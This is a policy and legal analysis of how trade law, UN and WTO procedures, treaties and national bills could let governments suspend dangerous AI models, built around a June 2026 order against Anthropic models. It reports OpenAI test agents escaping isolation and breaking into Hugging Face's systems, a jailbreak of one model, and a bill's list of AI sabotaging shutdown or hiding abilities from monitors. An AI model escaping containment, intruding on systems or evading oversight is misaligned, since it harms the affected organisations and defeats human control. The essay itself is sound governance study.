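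It would be even easier to use a suspension to extract market access. For example, a state with frontier developers could cut off a country until it dropped a tax on American technology companies. An early GATT working party considered this tactic for goods and described threats of export restrictions as a "bargaining weapon" for opening other countries' markets. It found nothing in the agreement to justify tying export licences for one product to import licences for another. The GATS has no general ban on export restrictions, so the same threat over a hosted model would probably be lawful. Maruyama and Wolff's scheme might help, since it would count harm to other states' imports as well as their exports, but there is no settled way to value lost access to a model.

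The June order does not look like an attempt of this kind. Britain asked for an exemption and was told it had no chance, whereas a government trying to sell exemptions would have left room to negotiate. But the chip licences of 2025 show that the same administration was willing to put a price on an export control.

An importing state could block a model until its developer handed over the weights or trade secrets. The developer's government might complain under the TRIPS Agreement, but Third World Network notes that it is unclear whether that agreement allows non-violation complaints.

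### The suspension that nobody orders

Past abuse can also stop a government from acting when it should. This failure is harder to document than abuse, because officials rarely publish orders they decided not to sign. International health offers a comparison. Critics accused the World Health Organization of overreacting to the mild flu pandemic of 2009. In 2014 it waited until 8 August to declare the Ebola outbreak in West Africa an international emergency, by which time nearly a thousand people had died. The Associated Press later published internal documents showing that senior officials had discussed a declaration in early June but worried that it would damage the affected countries' economies and anger their governments. The earlier criticism may have added to their caution, though the documents do not prove it.

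A regulator with alarming test results for an AI model could hesitate for similar reasons. Other governments would suspect protectionism, and after June 2026 they would also remember an emergency that rested on weaker evidence than officials had believed. María Pagán, then the US ambassador to the WTO, made a related complaint in January 2023, when she said the panel rulings suggest that a state may not protect itself "until after irreparable damage" has occurred. Her argument was weak for the steel tariffs and labels her government was defending, but it is much stronger for a model that could help someone make a virus, because the panels' definition of an emergency does not clearly cover a danger that nobody has yet exploited.

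Automatic rebalancing could make the hesitation worse. The cost of a suspension would depend on how much trade it stopped, whether or not the danger was real, so suspending the models with the most users would cost a government the most. The 60 days in Maruyama and Wolff's proposal would reduce this problem, because a regulator could suspend a model, test it and lift the order before any other state had the right to respond.

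## Suspensions agreed by many states

A regulator is less open to a charge of protectionism if twenty other governments suspend the same AI system on the same day. But trade law gives a group no more permission than it gives one state, so each government would still need its own exception. A group needs an order from the United Nations, a waiver from the WTO or a treaty of its own to get more legal protection.

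| Route | Who has to agree | Fastest precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel national orders | Each government, under its own law | Hours, as one state showed in June 2026 |
| UN Security Council decision | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | Four days (embargo on Iraq, 1990) |
| WTO waiver | Everyone in practice; 125 of 166 members if they vote | Six months (conflict diamonds, 2002–03) |
| Treaty restricting trade with outsiders | Every state that is to be bound | Over two years from signature to the first trade ban (ozone treaty, 1987–90) |

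Only parallel orders or a Security Council decision could stop a system within days. Parallel orders have no special protection at the WTO, but a suspension that ends within weeks hardly needs any. The slower routes suit bans that last for years and arrangements that states make before an emergency.

### An order from the Security Council

GATT Article XXI(c) and its counterpart in GATS Article XIV bis protect action that the UN Charter obliges a state to take, with no need to prove an emergency in international relations. The route has three steps:

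1. The Security Council determines under Article 39 of the Charter that there is a threat to the peace.
2. It decides under Article 41 that all UN members must cut economic relations or communications, in whole or in part. The article mentions "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which fits a hosted chatbot better than anything in the GATT.
3. Each government carries out the decision under its own law. The United States and the United Kingdom have had statutes for this since 1945 and 1946.

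The trade clauses protect only measures that states are obliged to take, so the Council has to order the suspension. A resolution that only recommends one would probably not be enough, and neither would a General Assembly vote.

The UN Security Council has interpreted threats to the peace more broadly than WTO panels have interpreted emergencies. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered every state to freeze terrorists' assets. In 2014 it called the Ebola epidemic a threat to international peace, although no state or armed group had caused it. It could therefore also call an AI agent that copies itself across borders without anyone directing it a threat to the peace. The emergency clause probably doesn't cover such a case.

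Any of the UN Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto an order to suspend an AI system. Most leading AI developers are based in the United States or China, and either government could block an order against its own companies. A government that supported such an order could usually stop the company without the Council. The Council would be most useful against a system that no single government could stop, such as an agent running on servers in fifty countries.

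Unrelated disputes can also delay it. The Council did not pass its first resolution on COVID-19 until 1 July 2020, five months after the World Health Organization (WHO) had declared an emergency, largely because the United States and China disagreed about whether to mention the WHO.

### A waiver from the WTO

A member that wants a waiver submits a request to the WTO council for the agreement concerned, and that council has up to 90 days to consider it. The General Council or a ministerial conference then decides. Members look for consensus first and have almost never voted since 1995.

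The waiver for conflict diamonds went smoothly. Rebels in Sierra Leone and Angola had paid for their wars with diamonds, and governments responded with the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme whose participants trade rough diamonds only with one another. Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone asked for a waiver in November 2002, and the General Council granted it in May 2003, backdated to the scheme's start on 1 January. Participants had to notify the WTO of their measures and consult any member that considered itself harmed. The waiver ran until the end of 2006, and members have since renewed it several times.

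WTO members said they were granting the diamond waiver for legal certainty, and left open whether the restrictions broke WTO rules. A group of states could likewise suspend an AI system first and ask for a backdated waiver later, but they would risk being refused.

On 2 October 2020 India and South Africa proposed suspending most intellectual property rules for COVID-19 products. More than 100 countries supported them, but the EU, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, which have large drug companies, did not. Ministers did not reach a decision until 17 June 2022, 20 months later, and it was far narrower than the proposal. It let eligible developing countries license the production of patented vaccines and export more of the output than the normal rules allow. These countries had to notify each licence and try to prevent re-export.

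The decision expires in June 2027, five years after members adopted it. Vaccine supply had already overtaken demand by the time of its adoption, and apparently no country has used it. Members also promised to decide within six months whether to include tests and treatments, but never agreed.

An AI waiver would look more like the vaccine case, because it would take sales from some of the world's most valuable companies. It would also need the support of developing countries, which make up most of the membership. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that these countries have often shaped multilateral rules and could do so for AI. They could reasonably ask for access to safe models in return.

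### Treaties that restrict trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under Article 4, members had to ban imports of these chemicals from non-members by the start of 1990. Later they also had to ban exports of the chemicals to non-members and imports from them of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. The article exempts a non-member that can show it meets the same limits. A GATT lawyer told the negotiators that GATT's general exceptions would probably cover the trade bans, and no state has challenged the bans.

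The threat seems to have worked. South Korea had planned to expand its production of the chemicals, but it also exported cars and appliances, and it joined in 1992 rather than risk losing those markets. By 2009 every UN member had joined, so no outsiders were left to punish. But in 1990 members had created a fund to pay for developing countries' switch to substitutes, and China and India joined only after that. The trade bans alone therefore do not explain the treaty's success.

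Under CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, the standing committee can recommend that members suspend wildlife trade with a member that issues fraudulent permits or fails to pass the necessary laws. The recommendation is not binding, but members generally follow it. After the committee recommended a suspension against Thailand in 1991, Thailand passed a new wildlife law and regained its trade the next year.

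A suspension against Mexico in March 2023 lasted 17 days. CITES had rejected Mexico's plan for stopping illegal fishing of totoaba, a fish caught in nets that also drown the vaquita, a porpoise. CITES lifted the suspension after Mexico submitted a better plan, though only about ten vaquitas were left. Guinea has been under a suspension since 2013 without satisfying the committee. These cases suggest that collective suspensions quickly change laws and plans in countries that depend on the trade, but they are weaker evidence of changes in practice.

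CITES could act this fast because its members had agreed on the committee and its procedure decades earlier. A similar committee under an AI treaty could recommend suspending a system within days, but governments would first have to negotiate and ratify the treaty.

### *Mexico–Soft Drinks* and the states that stay out

A treaty binds only the states that join it. If thirty countries agreed to block AI from non-members, India could stay out and complain at the WTO, where all thirty would still be bound by their commitments to it. The WTO panel might not take the treaty into account. In the crops case, the panel declined to consider the UN's protocol on the safety of modified organisms because some WTO members, including the United States, were not parties to it.

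The leading ruling is *Mexico–Soft Drinks* (2006). Mexico believed that the United States had broken its promises on sugar under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and was obstructing the agreement's dispute procedure. In 2002 it put a 20 per cent tax on soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar, which mainly hurt American corn syrup. It defended the tax under the GATT exception for measures needed to secure compliance with "laws or regulations", arguing that the tax was meant to make the United States comply with NAFTA.

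The Appellate Body rejected this defence because the phrase refers to a state's domestic law, not to another state's international obligations. It reasoned that panels would otherwise have to decide whether a state had breached treaties outside the WTO, which is not their job.

Members of an AI treaty could write its safety standard into their own laws and ban any product that failed it, since the Appellate Body has accepted that domestic rules may implement an international agreement. They would still have to show that the ban was necessary and applied evenly. They could not justify a trade ban as a way to enforce the treaty against another government.

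Some international lawyers think the ruling leaves room for countermeasures, in which a state suspends its own obligations to make another state stop breaking the law. They argue that WTO members never gave up this right for breaches of rules outside the WTO. Even if they are right, a country that never joined the AI treaty has not broken it, so the argument works only against treaty members that break it.

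### The health regulations as a model

The International Health Regulations coordinate emergency measures without a vote by governments. A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO's director-general consults a committee of experts, decides whether to declare an emergency, and issues temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed.

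States may go further than the recommendations, but only on scientific grounds and without restricting traffic more than necessary. A state that delays travellers or goods for more than 24 hours must explain its health reasons to the WHO within 48 hours, and the WHO can ask it to reconsider.

During COVID-19, the WHO was more successful at declaring an emergency than at restraining states' responses. Its emergency committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the director-general declared an emergency on 30 January, advising against limits on travel or trade. The United States announced entry restrictions the next day. By 27 February, 38 countries had reported measures that significantly interfered with international traffic, and by late April every destination that the UN's tourism agency monitored had some restriction. The WTO counted 80 countries and territories that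 had limited exports of medical supplies and similar goods, but only 13 WTO members, counting the EU as one, had notified it of their limits.

Some early border closures probably delayed the virus, so the states that ignored the WHO's advice were not clearly wrong. The regulations have no penalties, so the duty to give reasons was the only check on measures that made no sense. The WHO also depends on its largest members. The United States rejected the latest amendments to the regulations in 2025 and left the organisation in January 2026.

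A similar body for AI could declare an emergency within days and recommend suspending a particular model. Its recommendation would be strong evidence that the danger was real, and would help a small country show that it hadn't invented the danger to protect its own firms. The recommendation would not, however, excuse a breach of trade rules.

### What proposed AI agreements say about trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, for how well they regulate AI. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips and models to them. A country could lose its certificate if it failed to adopt these restrictions. Governments would then enforce the restrictions by default and would have to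 use political capital to avoid doing so. Trager, Harack and colleagues concede that this stronger version could unravel if a few large markets left.

They expect the restrictions to pass the WTO's necessity test because countries would base them on agreed safety standards. That is too optimistic for a ban based on country of origin, which could shut out a safe product because the exporting country lacked a certificate. In the shrimp dispute, the Appellate Body objected in 1998 that the United States was demanding essentially the same conservation programme from every exporting country. It upheld the American ban in 2001, after the United States had agreed to accept comparably effective programmes. A certification scheme would need the same flexibility, and preferably a way for a company in an uncertified country to prove that its own system was safe.

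The proposal would also be awkward to use in an emergency, because withdrawing a certificate would affect every AI company in the country, not just the one with the dangerous model. Trager and colleagues want governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit. They point out that 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention on civil aviation in about a month in 1944, but that convention did not enter into force until 1947. Governments could shorten the wait by applying a treaty provisionally, as they did with the GATT from 1948.

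*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and put the United States and China in charge. Members could sell AI chips to one another under a presumption of approval, while sales to outsiders would face a presumption of denial. The notes suggest that members could also bar outsiders from renting chips remotely or using AI models online. If a state were building superintelligence, members would normally try trade sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council before sabotage or military force.

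The ban on selling chips would be harder to defend under WTO law than cutting outsiders off from hosted models. The draft cites nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as precedents, but the WTO's security exceptions mention uranium and arms, not computing.

Under the draft's one fast procedure, the head of its technical body could immediately tighten the limits on training, chip clusters and research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. The body could also pause a training run that showed worrying results. But the draft is designed to prevent new models and to preserve access to existing ones considered safe, so it barely addresses a model already in public use that turns out to be dangerous.

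### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have discussed AI and trade throughout 2026, mostly in separate talks. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry said the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They also set up a Board of Trade to manage trade in non-sensitive goods, according to Traders Union's *White House outlines U.S.-China trade and investment boards after Beijing summit*. That presumably excludes advanced chips and frontier models.

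In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Their disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). None of these announcements included a joint rule on trade in AI.

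China would probably resist a treaty that relied on export bans. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report written largely by Chinese institutions, criticises export controls and "technological blockades" and calls for a system centred on the United Nations. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, China would help run the kind of controls it now complains about at the WTO, though it might object less if it had a veto over them.

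The incident channel could be useful sooner than any treaty. If a dangerous ability were found in both countries' models, the two governments could warn each other through the channel and each order its own developers to stop. Such orders would cover most frontier models without a vote at the UN or the WTO, but the channel does not oblige either government to act on a warning.

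## What a suspension clause for AI would need

Governments could build a clause for dangerous AI systems out of parts they already use, such as the alerts in EU food law and the fixed expiry date in the US surcharge law. Like every trade clause, it would cover only trade, so it would miss some of the most dangerous cases, which involve no trade.

### What a border measure cannot stop

A state that blocks downloads of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies people have already made. Blocking a foreign system does nothing about a domestic one with the same flaw, so the state also needs a law that covers its own developers.

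A trade clause also does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, because the company is not selling it and trading partners have no supply to suspend. In July 2026, for example, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep apart during a test found a way to communicate, and 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Perez. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

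An AI agent, which carries out tasks with little supervision, is also harder to stop than a chatbot. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene: the model, the agent's connections to other software, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Several companies usually control them. If the developer stops the model, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it already has. If a cloud company shuts down the program, someone can restart it elsewhere. None of these interventions reverses a payment the agent has already made.

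### How rarely anyone stops a harmful system

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, measured how often anyone stops an AI system that is doing harm. The data came from the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms that held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the method. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213.

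For each incident, the two models recorded what had stopped the system, whether a stop would have been possible, and, if not, what was missing. Their answers matched in about 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop was possible. Perez settled the disagreements by applying rules set in advance and reading the hardest cases.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, about four fifths of the total. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, developers and other private organisations made 76, government agencies 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Only 32 came from a cut-off built into the system.

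In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal authority to order it or nobody had built the technology to carry it out.

| Kind of case | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 |
| Harm from false or abusive information | 236 | 50 |
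| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| *All harms* | *506* | *126* |
| Of these, incidents involving agents | 5 | 30 |

The four-fifths figure probably overstates the problem, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that prevented harm rarely gets reported. The large share of legal gaps also depends on a coding rule, which Perez discloses, that counted deepfakes and other AI-generated material spread through platforms as legal gaps. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Someone who thinks the real obstacle is that nobody can reliably screen such material would move many of those cases to the other column. The result for agents depends much less on that rule, though it comes from only 35 incidents.

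Perez also surveyed forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding duty or power to stop anything: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU's act, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean acts target a running system. The others mostly stop a service or somebody's use of it. California's act, for example, requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labels that identify AI-generated content. None of the seven fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may restart.

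A trade clause gives a state no legal power to stop an AI system, so each state that signed one would also need a statute granting that power. The statute would have to require companies to maintain the technical means to stop their systems, especially agents.

### The existing mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Review | Restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
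| WTO safeguard (goods only) | Import surge that injures producers | National authority | 200 days at first; eight years in all for most states | WTO panel | By schedule, not evidence |
| WTO security exceptions | War or similar emergency; arms; nuclear materials | The state | None | WTO panel, which the US disputes | No rule |
| WTO general exceptions | Danger to life, health or public order | The state | None while the measure is necessary | WTO panel | No rule |
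| Urgent product rule (TBT Agreement) | Urgent safety or security problem | The state | Until the problem ends | WTO panel; comments from members | When the problem ends |
| Provisional food measure (SPS Agreement) | Suspected risk, too little evidence | The state | Review within a reasonable period | WTO panel | After the review |
| EU food emergency | Serious risk that member states cannot contain | European Commission | None, but a committee procedure within 10 working days | EU courts | Commission and committee |
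| EU AI Act, systems | Usually a breach that endangers people | National authority or AI Office | None; three months for objections to a national ban | Commission and courts | When the system complies |
| EU AI Act, models | Breach or systemic risk | European Commission | None | EU courts | No rule |
| EU data protection order | Breach of data protection rules | National authority | None, or three months for an urgent order by a non-lead authority | Courts | When the company complies |
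| US is-informed letter | Security risk from an export | Commerce Department | None | Courts, with no deadline | When the department chooses |

Most of the fast mechanisms in the table lack a time limit or a rule for restarting. The WTO safeguard has the most detailed timetable but cannot be used against a danger. A good clause would have to allow fast action against a danger and set a detailed timetable.

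### The bills in Congress and Vietnam's law

Lawmakers in the United States have begun to draft powers to block or suspend AI systems. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July, would give this power to the Department of Homeland Security. Anthropic also circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October.

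| Text | What the government must show | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident has happened | Homeland Security secretary | Before a House subcommittee |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Its Democratic co-sponsor has revised it |
| MONITOR Act | Nothing; a developer needs approval before release | Commerce Department regulator | Senate bill |
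| SAFE AI Act | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Commerce secretary | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court | Private draft |
| Vietnam's AI law | A serious incident | State agencies | In force since March 2026 |

The AI Kill Switch Act has the most detailed procedure. It covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if their developers earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The secretary could order "proportionate" action after a covered incident. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

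The bill's weakness is its list of incidents. The list covers cases where an AI system sabotages its own shutdown, hides its abilities from a monitor or pursues goals its developer did not intend. Other unintended conduct counts only if it has already killed at least ten people or caused $100 million of damage. The jailbreak of Fable 5 would not have qualified, and neither would a test showing that a chatbot can help a beginner make a virus. The list also excludes incidents in structured testing, so OpenAI could have argued that the July break-in did not count. The government would answer that the bill defines adversarial testing as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

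The FRONTIER Act would let the government act before anyone is hurt. According to the *FRONTIER Act section by section* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the Commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, on a preliminary determination. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) ties catastrophic risk to harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Because the power covers internal use, it would also apply to models that no trade clause can cover. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold is easy to check, but developers keep finding ways to train with less computation, so a dangerous model could fall below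 it.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as public use. The Commerce secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, though most of the act's other provisions would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act would avoid some emergencies by requiring approval in advance, but a licence does not help much when a flaw is found after release, as happened in June, when one turned up three days later.

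Anthropic's bill would make the government prove its case to a judge before it could block a model. Anthropic has an interest in this rule, which would have protected it in June. Judges hear urgent applications overnight, so the delay could be short. But "imminent catastrophic risk" is hard to prove within hours, when officials have one worrying test and no time to repeat it.

None of the American bills is close to becoming law. By mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that the Senate had no timetable for votes on its AI bills either. The July FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), but its lead Republican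 has not formally joined the revision. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

California's 2025 act on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but it doesn't create a power to stop an AI system. Perez points out that it also doesn't say what the authority receiving the report should do. In 2024, the governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully and to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure.

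Vietnam's law is in force, and Perez thinks it allocates responsibility more completely than any other national law in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension. The authorities can also stop a system without an incident if it poses a risk of serious harm, but only if it was running before the law took effect and its owner still has extra time to comply. That extra time ends in September 2027 at the latest. Apparently, neither power would cover a new model that tests showed to be dangerous until a serious incident occurred.

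### A promise as well as a permission

The June order probably breached no trade commitment, so an ordinary exception would have had no effect on it. A clause that only excuses breaches would bind importing states such as Indonesia but not the states that host the developers.

The agreement would therefore need a new promise that members will not cut off users in one another's territory except under the clause. The United States and China would give up the most by making it. In return, a member wanting to block an American or Chinese model would have to follow the same procedure, which would protect American and Chinese companies against bans like India's. That would probably not be enough for the United States, which wants less review of its security measures. Middle powers could still adopt the clause among themselves.

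The conditions below would apply to both import blocks and export cut-offs.

### When a state may act

A suspension clause could be triggered by actual harm or by a dangerous ability shown in a test. Waiting for harm prevents most false alarms, but it is useless against a model that could help cause one very large disaster. The clause should allow action when a particular system is likely to give serious help with killing people or disabling essential services, or is acting outside its operator's control. EU food law is the best precedent because it requires a likely serious risk but not actual harm.

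Based on the June episode, a suspension clause should apply only when a model's help goes well beyond what people can already get from other systems. Otherwise, officials would keep suspending models for abilities that a free competitor also has.

Words such as "serious" and "well beyond" will cause arguments in an emergency. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* suggests having officials work through realistic incidents beforehand, then replacing the thresholds they find hard to apply with measurable ones. For a biological risk, a measurable threshold might compare the share of beginners who complete a laboratory protocol with the model's help to the share who complete it with a search engine.

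The longer a suspension lasts, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Suppose a suspension costs a model's users C dollars a day, a dangerous model left running does D dollars of damage a day, and the chance that the danger is real is p. Leaving the model on costs p × D a day on average, so suspending it makes sense when p is greater than C/D. If the possible damage is a hundred times the cost of the suspension, a 1 per cent chance is enough. Nobody will know D precisely, but this is why a government may act on thin evidence on the first day. After two weeks, C has grown because customers have begun to leave, which raises the threshold, and testers have had time to learn more about whether the danger is real.

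One written, repeatable test should be enough for the first suspension order, which is roughly what the *Pfizer* judgment on antibiotics requires. To continue the suspension, the government should need an independent assessment that compares the model with others. The SPS Agreement's rule on provisional measures is the best template for this second stage because it obliges the state to seek the missing evidence.

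### Who decides, and what the order covers

A single minister can act within an hour, a committee is slower but catches mistakes, and a court is more independent than either. The clause should let one named minister sign the first order, provided a technical body has written down what it tested and found. The FRONTIER Act's written finding comes closest to this requirement. The clause should not follow South Korea, where the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown. Perez doubts that a power spread so widely would work in an actual emergency.

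The order should restrict only what is necessary to remove the immediate danger. The AI Kill Switch Act has a useful range of steps, from slowing a model down or disabling one ability to suspending it or moving its users to an earlier version. Because a narrow block takes time to build, the clause should allow a full stop until the developer has the block ready. The clause should also forbid treating users differently by nationality and leave access open to the developer's own engineers and to government testers.

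Some users cannot safely lose an AI system at short notice. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments. That duty does not belong in a trade clause, but without it officials would have to choose between leaving a dangerous model in use and suspending one that a hospital needs to function.

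The clause should give a government a grace period to show that it treats comparable systems equally. Having to test them all before suspending one would prevent it from acting quickly, but with no duty to test them it could stop a foreign model and leave a domestic one running. Ten days should be enough to run the same test on the main competitors, wherever they come from. The government should then suspend those that fail or explain why they differ. The opening clause of the WTO's general exceptions already requires something similar but sets no deadline.

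### How long the order lasts

The first order should lapse after 14 days unless the government confirms it on the stronger evidence. A shorter period would make officials rush the tests, and a longer one would let them delay them. EU food law allows 10 working days for the equivalent step, but a national ban under that law stays in force if nobody decides in time.

The suspension should last no more than 90 days in total. That is well under the 200 days allowed for a provisional safeguard and equal to the three months after which WHO recommendations lapse. To continue after that, a government would have to defend an ordinary ban under the general exceptions, with the full necessity test. It should not be able to suspend the system again under another law on the same facts, but new evidence should allow a new order at any time.

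### Reasons, review and notice

Within 24 hours the government should publish what kind of danger it sees, which system the order covers and which law it is using. The details of a jailbreak should stay secret, as confidential business information does in a safeguard report. But the developer needs to see the test itself to fix the flaw or dispute the finding.

Governments could avoid the clause's requirements by asking a company to withdraw a model voluntarily, as the White House first asked Anthropic to do. The clause should treat a request backed by a threat as an order. Threats would often be hard to prove, so this rule would probably cover only the most obvious cases.

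The AI Kill Switch Act's timetable for review is a good start. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, the order stays in force meanwhile, and an answer is due in five days. But the secretary who signed the order also decides the petition, which fails if the secretary does not answer. The company can then go to a federal appeals court, which has no deadline. The clause should give the five-day decision to a standing body outside the ministry, with technical staff and clearance to see secret evidence. Customers should also be able to submit evidence, since they may know about harm that neither the developer nor the government has measured.

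A government that suspends an AI system should notify other governments within 24 hours, the time the International Health Regulations allow for reporting a possible emergency. An ally that uses the same model in its hospitals needs to know, and a rival is less likely to suspect a trade war if it learns the reason early. Because some recipients might try to exploit the flaw, the notice should describe the test's result but not its method, which the government could share privately with safety institutes it trusts.

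### Compensation and restart

If a state had to compensate its trading partners for every suspension, it would hesitate when it should act, but if it never had to, it would lose nothing from a false alarm. The clause should protect a state that followed the procedure from rebalancing for the full 90 days, as the safeguards agreement does for three years. If the state skipped the procedure, or the reviewers found that it never had the required evidence, harmed states should be able to withdraw benefits of equal value from the first day. Arbitrators would need an agreed method for valuing the loss of a hosted model, perhaps based on what customers paid for it.

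The government should say within 72 hours of the order which test the developer must pass to restart the system and who will judge the result. The best example is Italy's published list of conditions for ChatGPT. The conditions should concern only the danger that led to the order, because wider terms like those Anthropic accepted in June would reward governments for suspending models.

Perez makes a similar proposal for domestic law. The government would have to give reasons for an emergency order and name the conditions for restart and who certifies that they are met. The order would expire unless the government showed again that it was necessary. Perez would also let the government send orders to cloud companies and other infrastructure operators, which would help against an agent whose developer cannot or will not stop it.

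### June 2026 under this clause

The clause's deadlines run from the moment the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic.

| Time | What happened | Under the clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friday 12 June, 5:21 pm | Letter bars all foreign nationals from both models, with no explanation | Order describes the danger, attaches the test and covers Fable 5 for all users |
| That evening | Anthropic switches off both models for everyone | Anthropic switches off Fable 5; approved partners keep Mythos 5 |
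| Saturday, 5:21 pm | No government notice | Public notice; other governments informed |
| Sunday, 5:21 pm | Nothing | Last moment for Anthropic to ask for review |
| Monday 15 June, 5:21 pm | Talks have begun that day | Conditions for restart are due |
| Friday 19 June | Talks continue | Reviewers decide |
| Monday 22 June | Talks continue | Results of the same test on rival models are due |
| Friday 26 June, 5:21 pm | Mythos 5 returns for more than 100 organisations | Order lapses unless confirmed |
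| Tuesday 30 June | Controls end | Order may continue if confirmed |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier | Fable 5 returns by now at the latest if the classifier passes |

Most users would have noticed little difference on the first evening, because Anthropic had no narrower block ready and Fable 5 would still have gone offline worldwide. But Mythos 5 would probably have stayed on, because the jailbreak got around protections that Mythos 5 mostly lacked. If officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, they would have had to make a separate finding and show the intelligence to the reviewers. Britain's AI Security Institute could have continued its tests, and Anthropic's foreign engineers could have worked on the repair.

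The larger difference would have come in the first week. If Anthropic had received a written test on Friday evening, it could have started running the same tasks on other models that weekend. Anthropic later found that other models matched the most serious result. If the reviewers had confirmed this by 19 June, the order would have failed the condition that a model must offer much more help than others already do, and Fable 5 would have come back 12 days earlier.

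That is the optimistic version, since reviewers might not have trusted the developer's own tests, or might have wanted to wait for the department's comparison on 22 June. Even then, the order would probably have lapsed on 26 June, five days before Fable 5 returned, because there was no evidence to confirm it.

### If the danger had been real

If the jailbreak had instead let beginners break into hospital networks, and no other model could do this, the clause would not have slowed the shutdown. A minister could still have signed the order at once, and a request for review would not have suspended it. The comparison with rival models would have supported the government, which could have confirmed the order by 26 June. Anthropic's new classifier was ready around 30 June, so Fable 5 would have returned about when it did.

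The risk is that the reviewers decide wrongly. If they had released a dangerous model on 19 June, attackers could have used it for 12 days until the new classifier was ready. When the evidence is close, reviewers could reduce this risk by lifting an order in stages, starting with approved organisations. The automatic lapse carries a similar risk, since an overworked department might miss the date and let an order lapse even though the danger was real.

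Leaving Mythos 5 on would also have been risky. If a hostile group did have access through one of the partners, the narrow order would have let that access continue over the weekend, until officials made a second finding. Public notice carries a smaller risk, because it might prompt attackers to look for the same weakness in other models still online.

The clause would also cost money before any emergency. Testing several rival models in ten days takes trained staff, access to the models and agreed tests. A government that started assembling these only on the day of the order would miss every deadline after the first.
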